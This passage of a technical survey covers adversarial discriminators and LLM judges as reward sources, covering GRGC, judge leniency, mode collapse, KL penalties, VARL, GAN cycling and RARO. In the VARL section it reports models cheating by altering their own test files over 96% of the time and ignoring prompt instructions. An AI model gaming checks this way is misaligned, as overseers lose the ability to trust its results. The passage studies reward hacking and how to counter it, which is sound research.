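GAD combines an adversarial discriminator with GRPO, so both problems can occur together. Its discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, while GRPO uses only the differences among the scores of the student's eight answers. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, from September 2026, proves that learning to separate teacher from student works against distinguishing among the student's own answers.

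For a single prompt, the discriminator's loss is the average of $\log(1+e^{r_i-D(y)})$, where $r_i$ is the score of the student's $i$-th answer and $D(y)$ is the teacher's score. This function curves upward, so if the teacher's score and the student's average are fixed, the loss is lowest when all the student's scores are equal, even if the answers differ. For example, if the teacher scores 3, two student answers that score 1 each give a loss of 0.13, while scores of 2 and 0 give 0.18.

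The result doesn't mean the scores must collapse, because the teacher's score and the student's average also change during training. It is also compatible with the earlier result that an ideal pairwise discriminator encodes the density ratio, which differs between answers, because that ratio emerges only if the same answer sometimes comes from the teacher and sometimes from the student. Long answers almost never repeat, so each student answer appears in the data only as a loser. Any useful ordering among them has to come from the discriminator's generalization.

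The study measured how often this happens across every group in a 1,500-step run with a 3-billion-parameter student. It counted a group as nearly flat if its standard deviation was below 15% of the overall standard deviation at that step. About 8.5% of GAD's groups were nearly flat in each third of training. In a test on a smaller student, doubling the number of answers per group only reduced the share from 7.98% to 6.83%.

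The study's correction, groupwise reward geometry conditioning (GRGC), has two parts. The first adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group's sorted scores toward evenly spaced percentiles of a bell curve. The second raises the magnitude of each standardized score to the power 1.5, keeping its sign, before GRPO uses it. A score of 2 becomes 2.83 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.35, so clear differences count for more. With GRGC, at most 1.9% of groups had nearly flat scores in any third of training, and each of those groups contained eight identical answers.

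The students also improved. These scores come from a language-model judge on held-out chatbot conversations, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher:

| Student | Supervised | GAD | GAD with GRGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.06 | 48.44 | 50.19 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.43 | 46.05 | 47.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.99 | 46.51 | 49.07 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.04 | 42.57 | 44.68 |

GRGC's gains are larger than GAD's original gains over supervised training, and for the smallest student, GAD alone did worse than supervised training. Human raters showed the same trend. But flat groups are probably only part of the explanation. For the Qwen 3B student, the spreading penalty alone lowered the score from 48.44 to 47.52 after one adversarial epoch, but raised it from 48.52 to 49.60 after two. The power transform alone, which leaves the discriminator's training unchanged, gave 48.88 after one epoch.

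Spreading scores out also can't make their order correct. In the study, adding 10% noise left the top answer in place 91% of the time with GRGC and 80% of the time with GAD. GRGC's ranking is therefore more stable, but its top answer may still not be the best one.

### Too accurate or too coarse?

A discriminator that scores every generated answer near zero is correct, but it has become too accurate for telling real answers from generated ones to remain a useful task. A language-model judge with no real examples isn't doing that task. If it gives every answer the same score, it is more likely to be too lenient, or to use a scale too coarse to show differences it could otherwise detect.

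Weakening or smoothing an overpowering discriminator can help, but a coarse judge needs the opposite remedy, which is to make finer distinctions. RARO, a method for training reasoning models, deals with overpowering by letting its referee declare a tie between the expert's answer and the player's, which allows an outcome between winning and losing.

Recent measurements mostly show that language-model judges are lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also the most valid ones.

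Jain and colleagues measured judges in evaluation rather than training, but their figures suggest how such a judge would affect training. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, and 7.5% of comments are invalid, as in their data. If its errors are independent, it accepts all eight comments in a group about 63% of the time. Those comments all get the same score, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. In the remaining groups, about two-thirds of the comments the judge rejects are valid, so GRPO would often penalize valid comments.

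Prompts can make judges more lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) showed a few graded examples to a judge of answers about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. Examples skewed toward rejection left the judge within 1.5 points of the consensus. None of these studies found a judge that rejected nearly everything.

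Uniform acceptance is not universal either. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found none that came close to giving every item the same label. The most lopsided result on any task had an entropy of 0.881 bits, about a 70–30 split for a two-way decision. But those judges saw a wide variety of items, while a GRPO group contains one model's answers to one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes the same distinction. A judge's scores can correlate moderately with the truth overall, mostly because the judge can tell easy prompts from hard ones, even if it is poor at picking the best answer to a given prompt.

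Having the judge compare answers it scored equally can reveal a coarse scale. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the stronger of two judges gave 274 descriptions a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9, so about half of the pairs it was supposed to distinguish were tied. When it ranked the same descriptions instead, only 2.7% of pairs were tied and its accuracy rose. The weaker judge was more accurate when scoring but less accurate when ranking. For pairs that were truly almost equal, every method was close to chance.

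Ties reduce the number of training pairs in self-play. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a model scored four of its own answers to each of 5,000 prompts, but each round produced only about 2,960 to 3,700 usable pairs. Ties account for at least some of the missing pairs. A judge can also saturate unnoticed when training uses a second reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge's score for reasoning with a check of whether the result works, and proves that if the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, GRPO ranks them by the check alone.

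In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a travel-planning agent using a judge whose scores were coarse and noisy. As the agent improved, its scores clustered between 0.8 and 0.9, and rescoring the same plan changed its score about as much as scores differed between plans. Training with GRPO on these scores left the agent's win rate against a fixed baseline at 16.4%, where it had started. When the judge compared plans in a knockout tournament and GRPO used the resulting ranks, the win rate rose to 41.8%.

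That comparison overstates the benefit of ranking, because the tournament judge also saw the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the scoring judge saw only the final plans. Ranking also still amplifies noise, because eight ranks always produce the same eight advantages, even if the plans are equally good. A tournament therefore helps only to the extent that the judge's comparisons are more reliable than its scores.

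Scores can also bunch together because the answers really are alike. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a model that judged its own answers and trained on pairs of the best and worst. Over four rounds, the score gap between the two, as measured by a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. The training gradient shrank too because the answers had become more similar, which a sharper referee could not have changed. The researchers instead took most of the rejected answers from the model as it was before self-play, and the better answers from a temporary version trained one step ahead. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 19.69% to 29.44% with about the same computation.

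## Mode collapse and the loss of variety

A generator has collapsed when it produces only a small part of the variety in the real data, as when a face generator keeps making the same few faces. Scoring encourages this because a generator facing a fixed discriminator does best by making only the highest-scoring output. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse toward a single point.

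A generator that has begun to repeat itself can return to varied output only if the discriminator's scores change, so a GAN's variety depends on how quickly and reliably the discriminator detects repetition.

### Scoring one image or a whole batch

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) attributed collapse to discriminators that process each image separately. When a generator begins to collapse, the discriminator's gradients push many similar images in the same direction, and nothing pushes them apart. Once the images have become identical, the discriminator learns to reject them, but they all get the same gradient and so move together to a new point.

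Their solution, minibatch discrimination, gives the discriminator information about the rest of the batch. An extra layer turns each image's features into several short lists of numbers and compares these lists between images. For the $b$-th list, it calculates how close image $i$ is to the others:

$$o_b(x_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(-\|M_{i,b}-M_{j,b}\|_1\big)$$

Here $M_{i,b}$ is the list for image $i$, and the distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding entries. In a batch of four images that are all 3 apart, each image has a closeness of 0.15. If the distances shrink to 0.1, the closeness rises to 2.71. The discriminator still scores each image separately, but it can now treat a closeness of 2.71 as a sign of a fake. The generator can then raise its scores by making its images less alike.

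When a GAN used this layer, people could tell its handwritten digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. For small color photographs, they were right 78.7% of the time. Removing the layer greatly lowered the Inception Score, more than removing the category labels from training did. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) reports that a later system, Progressive GAN, used a simpler version that measures how much each feature varies across the batch.

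A reward model or judge that scores one answer at a time has the weakness Salimans and colleagues described. GRPO handles a group of answers together but compares only their scores. Suppose seven of eight answers are the same joke, which scores 9, and the eighth is a different joke that scores 8. Each copy of the repeated joke gets an advantage of +0.38, and the different joke gets −2.65.

### Anticipating the discriminator's response

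Metz and colleagues left the discriminator's inputs alone and changed the generator's objective. Before each generator update, their program simulates $K$ further updates of the discriminator. The generator then trains against the discriminator that would result:

$$f_K(\theta_G,\theta_D)=f\big(\theta_G,\;\theta_D^{K}(\theta_G,\theta_D)\big)$$

where $f$ is the usual GAN objective and $\theta_D^K$ stands for the discriminator's parameters after the simulated updates. Those parameters depend on the generator's outputs, so the generator's gradient gains a term for how the discriminator would react. Collapsing onto one image may score well against the current discriminator, but it scores badly against one that has had $K$ updates to learn to reject that image. The real discriminator then takes a single ordinary step.

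This differs from giving the discriminator $K$ real updates between generator updates, where the generator would still treat each new discriminator as fixed.

Metz and colleagues first tested the method on points from eight clusters arranged in a ring. An ordinary GAN covered one cluster at a time and kept moving around the ring, while one with 10 simulated updates spread out over all eight. They then built a dataset of images that each combined three handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many of them each generator produced:

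| Simulated updates | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

Ten simulated updates helped in both cases, but doubling the size of the smaller discriminator helped more. Unrolling also requires a discriminator that learns during training, because a frozen one has no updates to simulate.

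### Counting a GAN's distinct images

Arora and colleagues had proved that a discriminator of limited size can't ensure that a generator's output is fully varied, but they had not shown that real training produces generators with limited variety. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tested whether it does, using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share one of the 365 possible birthdays is above 50%. Duplicates become likely once the sample size is around the square root of the number of possibilities. If duplicates are common in batches of $s$ images, the generator probably makes no more than about $s^2$ different ones.

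Generated images are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and a person checked them. These are the batch sizes at which a duplicate became at least as likely as not:

| Generator | Images | Batch size | Implied number of distinct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Celebrity faces | 400 | 160,000 |
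| ALI | Celebrity faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN | Dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Birds | 500 | 250,000 |

The DCGAN had trained on more than 200,000 photographs and made fewer different faces than that. The duplicated faces did not match any training photograph, so it wasn't just copying. When Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator, variety grew roughly in proportion to its size and then leveled off. This agrees with the theory and with Metz and colleagues' results for larger discriminators.

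The test can underestimate variety, because a generator that makes one particular image 10% of the time will probably repeat it within 20 samples, however varied the rest are. Arora and Zhang argue that such an imbalance would itself be a failure. The test also needs sharp images, since people can't reliably tell whether two blurry faces are the same.

### How small score differences grow

When a language model trains on a frozen referee's scores, developers usually counter the same incentive with a KL penalty. To find out how much variety the penalty preserves, let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ over all answers, and let $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}/Z$. The objective then becomes

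$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

This is the identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses. The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the model being trained, and the last divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, which proves that the reweighted reference model is the best solution. For any two answers,

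$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\Big(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose that a model asked for a joke is equally likely to tell one about a cat or one about a dog, and that a reward model scores the cat joke 1.2 and the dog joke 1.0. With $\beta=0.05$, the difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds by $e^4$, or about 55:

| $\beta$ | Cat joke | Dog joke |
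|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 2 in a billion |

Real training moves toward this optimum but usually stops before reaching it. If both jokes scored the same, their odds would stay as they were in the reference model, so the penalty can't add variety that the reference model lacks.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that is possible under the reference model keeps some probability. That is true but offers little protection, since the remaining probability can be very small. A sample of a hundred jokes would contain about two dog jokes at $\beta=0.05$ and almost certainly none at $\beta=0.01$.

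### Measured losses in language models

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories that a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, would prefer to human stories written for the same prompts. After training, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% of the model's stories were overwritten, which was rare with the other training methods in the study.

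Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured where variety disappears in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a share of the variety in the original pretrained model:

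| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

The Think model was trained on reasoning from only two other models and lost most of its variety in supervised training, before any training on preferences or rewards. The Instruct model's supervised examples came from more sources. It lost less variety at that stage and more during DPO, where its data included preferences from GPT judges. The Think model may have lost little during DPO only because little variety remained by then.

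RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all its variety, which shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce a model's variety. However, its rewards came largely from tasks with checkable answers, so it is weaker evidence about training on a learned referee's scores.

The trained models often produced text with more varied wording but much the same meaning. On creative-writing prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure that counts only repeated phrases, like the Self-BLEU score from the text-GAN studies, could miss this kind of collapse.

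Some of the variety disappeared because the models gave fewer wrong answers, which is no loss to users. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers. They found that 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. In creative writing, Think and Instruct each lost 63% of their variety, but a judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept its variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

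### Referee, data or algorithm?

Researchers disagree about what causes this narrowing. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute it to the training objective. They argue that the solution that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is itself narrow, so a model that loses variety is optimizing the objective correctly. They propose rescaling the rewards so that the ideal solution gives substantial probability to every high-scoring kind of answer.

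*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that the objective is at fault, because maximizing average reward causes the collapse and the KL penalty only resists it. Its remedy divides each reward by the probability of the output, so an output's reward falls as it becomes more common, as it does with a discriminator that keeps learning. In the joke example, without a KL penalty, this would produce the cat joke 55% of the time and the dog joke 45%, in proportion to their scores.

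Others blame the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing to reverse KL and calls forward KL the ideal replacement, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a forward-KL penalty also lets one strategy take over if its score advantage is large enough relative to $\beta$.

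The proof is correct, but the direction of the KL penalty still makes a big difference. With forward KL, the dog joke would keep an 11% share at $\beta=0.05$ and 2.4% at $\beta=0.01$. Its share shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$, whereas with reverse KL it shrinks exponentially.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark each answer as right or wrong. Ideally, training would remove the wrong answers and keep the right ones in the same proportions as in the reference model. If the model can't represent that distribution exactly and $\beta$ is small, training tends to settle on a few answers that the model can reliably get right.

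*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main cause of mode collapse is the preference data. People who compare answers tend to favor familiar text, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfect estimate of people's preferences would preserve this bias, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it. The same paper found that supervised training doesn't always reduce variety, since some models' output was more varied than the text it was supposed to match.

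The evidence is also mixed on whether preference training or the training examples cause the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised training preserved variety and DPO, a form of preference training, reduced it. For between 40% and 79% of the questions on a truthfulness test, the trained model's answers all meant the same thing. Another study it cites traced a model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

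These explanations are partly compatible. In the formula for $\pi^*$, the two jokes' odds depend on the difference in their scores divided by $\beta$. That difference might reflect real quality, people's taste for familiar jokes or a mistake by the referee, and a small $\beta$ magnifies them all equally. A slight bias in the data can then become a near-total preference in the model. But this effect can't explain the Think model's large loss of variety during supervised training, because no referee was scoring its answers at that stage.

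### VARL: multiplying correctness by resemblance

A discriminator that keeps learning can counteract this narrowing by giving overused outputs lower scores. An ominous tone would lower an output's score until the model used that tone about as often as people do.

Damani and colleagues built on this in a method called VARL, for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the reward is

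$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is correct}]\times D(\phi(y),x)$$

The first factor is 1 if the output passes a check and 0 if it fails. The second is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a human demonstration. The function $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input. GRPO trains the model with the product as its reward, while the discriminator trains on demonstrations and on the model outputs that pass the check. Damani and colleagues updated the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch was below 80%, to keep it from overpowering the model.

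Because the factors are multiplied, an output must both be correct and look human to score well. Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks.

For stories, the "check" was whether the judge preferred the model's story to a human one. The discriminator received Gemini's short description of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to GPT-5.5, a stronger judge. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but also produced the ominous, overwritten stories described above.

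To measure variety, Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories by 15 features, including genre, tone, pacing and type of ending. They calculated the average entropy of these features and how far their frequencies were from those in human stories. Stories from judge-only training had the lowest entropy and were the farthest from human stories, while VARL's did much better on both measures. A stronger KL penalty brought the judge-only model's stories closer to human ones but limited its win rate. Even at the strongest penalty tested, 0.01, they were not as close as VARL's.

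This comparison somewhat favors VARL, because several of the 15 features, such as tone and plot, resemble what Gemini's descriptions covered. VARL might not preserve variety in features that the descriptions left out. When the discriminator read the full stories instead of the descriptions, it relied heavily on length, rewards were lower, and training was less stable.

For bug fixing, the check was whether a repaired program passed its tests, and the demonstrations were repairs by human programmers. VARL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 50% to 65%, about the same gain as training on the tests alone. The model trained only on the tests often rewrote whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to. The model trained with VARL made changes about as small as the human programmers' repairs.

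In the third task, the model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, then return both its solution and the file that would test it, so it could cheat by changing the test file. When the reward came only from the test, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, with or without a KL penalty. With VARL, it cheated 1% of the time, and its true success rate rose from 20% to 60%.

VARL's model started cheating around step 30 but soon stopped, probably because the discriminator learned to recognize altered test files as the model's work. About 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating, so exact imitation would have produced a worse result, with the model cheating about 10% of the time.

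Damani and colleagues also trained models on the discriminator's score alone. These models kept a human style in all three tasks, but their win rate against human stories rose only slightly, and they barely improved at fixing bugs or solving the number puzzles. A discriminator can easily learn from examples that human repairs are small, but learning to tell whether a repair works is much harder. In these experiments, the discriminator preserved style and variety, while the other reward produced nearly all the gain in ability.

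### Live music accompaniment

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, tested a similar idea on a model that plays chords along with a live melody, choosing each chord without knowing the next note. Its main reward came from frozen networks trained to recognize which chords and melodies go together, and a model can earn a high reward from them by repeating a few safe chords.

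They added a discriminator that received only the chords and learned to tell the model's sequences from those in real songs. The total reward was the sum of the harmony score, penalties for breaking rules, and $-\log(1-D)$. After a warm-up, they updated the discriminator only when the average reward it gave the model had been above 1, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63. The discriminator was updated just 67 times during the model's 1,000 updates.

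The table shows how often the melody note belonged to the chord, and a measure of variety called the Vendi Score, which estimates the number of clearly different chord sequences in a set:

| Source of chords | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
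| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Reinforcement learning without the discriminator improved harmony but cut variety by nearly a third. Adding the discriminator restored most of the variety without hurting harmony. Both versions had a KL penalty, a bonus for random choices and a penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row, so those measures weren't enough to preserve variety by themselves. The discriminator had a similar effect with a version of GRPO, raising variety from 16.9 to 26.6.

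This is consistent with the finding that text GANs lost entropy as soon as adversarial updates began. Those GANs started from maximum-likelihood models, and the music model with a discriminator was also less varied than its maximum-likelihood version. But that version was more varied than real songs, especially on a collection of songs left out of training, where it scored 16.4 and the real songs scored 11.0. The model with a discriminator scored 11.3, much closer to the real songs, and a third model, without a discriminator, scored 8.0.

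Twelve experienced musicians also played with three of the systems and, on average, rated the model with the discriminator highest for harmony, speed of adaptation and their sense of control. Its lead over an earlier reinforcement learning system, ReaLchords, was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept playing the same two chords. But ReaLchords also trained on fewer songs and without the bonus for random choices, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

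Doubling the discriminator's weight reduced variety slightly, from 26.6 to 26.3, and lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords reduced variety to 23.5, perhaps because it began to memorize particular songs. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties, the model learned to produce invalid chord sequences, even though the discriminator was still training on the model's outputs.

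## Cycling and forgetting when player and referee train together

A collapsed generator usually moves from one output to another. Once the discriminator learns to reject the current output, the generator switches to a different one, and it may later return to the first. Metz and colleagues saw this in an ordinary GAN trained on data arranged in a ring of eight clusters. Such cycles can come from the interaction between the two networks' updates, or from a discriminator that forgets what it learned about earlier outputs. Training the discriminator on stored old outputs helps with forgetting but not with the interaction.

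### The Dirac-GAN

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduced a GAN to two parameters, $\theta$ for the generator and $\psi$ for the discriminator. All the real data sit at 0 on a line. The generator always outputs the point $\theta$, and the discriminator gives any point $x$ the score $\psi x$. This model is called the Dirac-GAN because a distribution concentrated on one point is a Dirac distribution. Its only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, where the generator matches the data and every point gets the same score.

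In a linear version, without the usual logarithms, the generator moves to raise its score while the discriminator changes its slope to lower it. If both update at the same time with step size $h$, then

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+h\,\psi_k,\qquad \psi_{k+1}=\psi_k-h\,\theta_k$$

(Mescheder and colleagues give generated points the high scores, which only reverses the direction of the motion.) Suppose the generator starts at 1, the discriminator starts with no slope, and $h=0.1$:

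| Step | Generator's output, $\theta$ | Discriminator's slope, $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 |
| 47 | −0.04 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 |

The generator reaches the data around step 16, but the discriminator's slope is steepest then and pushes the generator past the data. The discriminator has to reverse its slope, and by the time the slope is flat, the generator is on the other side of the data and farther away than when it started.

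Squaring and adding the two updates shows how fast the loop grows:

$$\theta_{k+1}^2+\psi_{k+1}^2=(1+h^2)\,(\theta_k^2+\psi_k^2)$$

The distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ at every step. With $h=0.1$, that is about 0.5% a step, or 37% over a full loop of 63 steps. A smaller step size slows the growth but can't reverse it, and with infinitely small steps the pair would stay on a circle. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the distance also grows with the ordinary GAN loss. Alternating updates, in which the discriminator responds to the generator's new position, avoid the growth at moderate step sizes, but the pair still circles without settling.

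This instability occurs only when the data lie on a thin sheet, as photographs probably do. If the data are spread slightly around the sheet, training can converge in theory, but the circling fades very slowly.

### Friction from a gradient penalty

Near the equilibrium, nothing in the game pushes the discriminator's slope toward zero. Even if the generator starts exactly on the data, a steep slope doesn't increase the discriminator's loss, and that slope then pushes the generator away from the data.

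The zero-centered penalties $R_1$ and $R_2$ make a steep slope costly. The gradient of $\psi x$ is $\psi$ everywhere, so both penalties reduce to $\gamma\psi^2/2$ in the Dirac-GAN, and the discriminator's update becomes

$$\psi_{k+1}=\psi_k-h\,(\theta_k+\gamma\,\psi_k)$$

The extra term works like friction on a pendulum. With $h=0.1$, a penalty of $\gamma=0.1$ just offsets the growth, so the pair keeps circling. At $\gamma=1$, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by an average of 4.6% a step. After 63 steps it is roughly 5% of its starting value, whereas without the penalty it would have grown to 137%. At $\gamma=2$, the pair moves toward the equilibrium without circling.

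Adding noise to the real and generated points also makes training converge. The Wasserstein GAN and WGAN-GP don't generally converge here if the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. The best Wasserstein critic has a slope of 1 when the generator is on one side of the data and −1 when it is on the other, so the slope has to change sign whenever the generator crosses over, and a few gradient steps can't do that.

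Mescheder and colleagues extended the result for $R_1$ and $R_2$ to larger GANs, but only when training starts close to an equilibrium where the generator matches the data exactly. With $R_1$, they trained a generator on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, where training without a penalty quickly collapsed. $R_1$ alone isn't always enough, since Huang and colleagues later needed $R_2$ as well.

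### Discriminators that forget

The Dirac-GAN's discriminator stores no information about earlier outputs, because its single parameter sets only the current slope of the score. A large network could in principle detect all the generator's past faults at once. But it usually trains only on the generator's latest outputs, and neural networks that learn one task after another tend to lose the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

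Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, showed cycling and forgetting on a ring of eight clusters. They trained small networks with plain gradient descent and recorded the discriminator's scores during training. At step 3,500, the discriminator classified the generator's outputs from step 3,000 as real. It had learned to give low scores to the area around the current outputs and higher scores to almost everything farther away, including places with no data. The generator therefore moved away from its last position rather than toward the data, and circled the ring indefinitely.

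They found the same behavior in a GAN trained on handwritten digits. They took real images, changed each one gradually along a line in a random direction, and plotted the discriminator's scores. A good discriminator should score the real image highest and give lower scores as the image gets noisier on either side. After 100,000 training steps, the score fell steadily along the whole line for every image, and after 200,000 it rose along the same line. The discriminator had learned which side of the real images the fakes were on, which no longer helped once the fakes moved.

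Forgetting was less severe in a convolutional network trained on faces, and the network produced recognizable images, but forgetting returned on a more varied set of small photographs. Thanh-Tung and Tran attribute it to the discriminator's updates, which use no information from earlier generators, and to differences between successive generators, which can be so large that learning about one overwrites what the discriminator had learned about another. Gradient penalties also reduce forgetting, as do optimizers with momentum, which carry some of the previous updates forward.

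Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, tried to protect the discriminator's memory in its weights. Their method estimates how much each parameter mattered for recognizing earlier outputs, then adds a penalty for changing it:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i S_i\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of the discriminator's parameters, $\bar\theta_i$ is a weighted average of its earlier values, and $S_i$ is that parameter's importance. Parameters that mattered little can still adapt to the current generator. The importance of old versions fades over time, because otherwise the penalty would lock in what the discriminator learned at the start of training, when it was still inaccurate. The method needs only two running totals per parameter and no stored outputs. Liang and colleagues report better results on two sets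 of images and on image captions.

### History buffers

Storing old outputs is simpler and is now more common in the language-model work described here. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) used a history buffer of old outputs in a system that made computer-generated pictures of eyes look real. They wanted to use the pictures to train a second network to estimate where a person is looking. A simulator sets the direction of each eye it draws, so its pictures come already labeled, but a network trained on them does less well on photographs.

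The generator, called a refiner, edits the simulator's pictures, and a discriminator compares the results with real photographs. Half of the refined pictures in each discriminator batch come from the current refiner and half from a buffer of earlier ones. After each step, new pictures replace randomly chosen ones in the buffer, so most of its pictures are recent but a few old ones remain for a long time. The reasoning is that a refined picture is fake no matter when the refiner made it.

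The buffer made a big difference to the gaze estimates on real photographs:

| Pictures used for training | Average error |
|---|---|
| Straight from the simulator | 11.2° |
| Refined, without a history buffer | 12.2° |
| Refined, with a history buffer | 7.8° |

Without the buffer, refining the pictures made them less useful. The refiner added obvious artifacts, especially around the corners of the eyes. Shrivastava and colleagues had predicted that the refiner would bring back artifacts the discriminator had forgotten. The table doesn't show how much the error varies between training runs, but a difference of 4.4 degrees is large.

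A buffer of old generator outputs wouldn't stop the circling in the Dirac-GAN. If half of the discriminator's training points came from the buffer, its slope would respond partly to the generator's past positions. The correction would therefore come late, and the loops would widen slightly faster. Old outputs help only if the discriminator has enough capacity to recognize past and present faults separately.

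VARL uses two buffers for its discriminator, one with the latest outputs and one with a random sample from all of training. Damani and colleagues cite forgetting and cycling as the reason.

### RARO: one model as player and referee

The most detailed evidence about forgetting in a language-model referee comes from RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) wanted to teach a model to reason using only questions and expert answers. Maximum likelihood can't do this directly because the examples don't include the reasoning behind each answer, and summing the probabilities of every possible line of reasoning would take far too much computation.

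RARO uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it gets the question along with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and reasons about which is the expert's. It can also declare a tie. On mathematics problems, the rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
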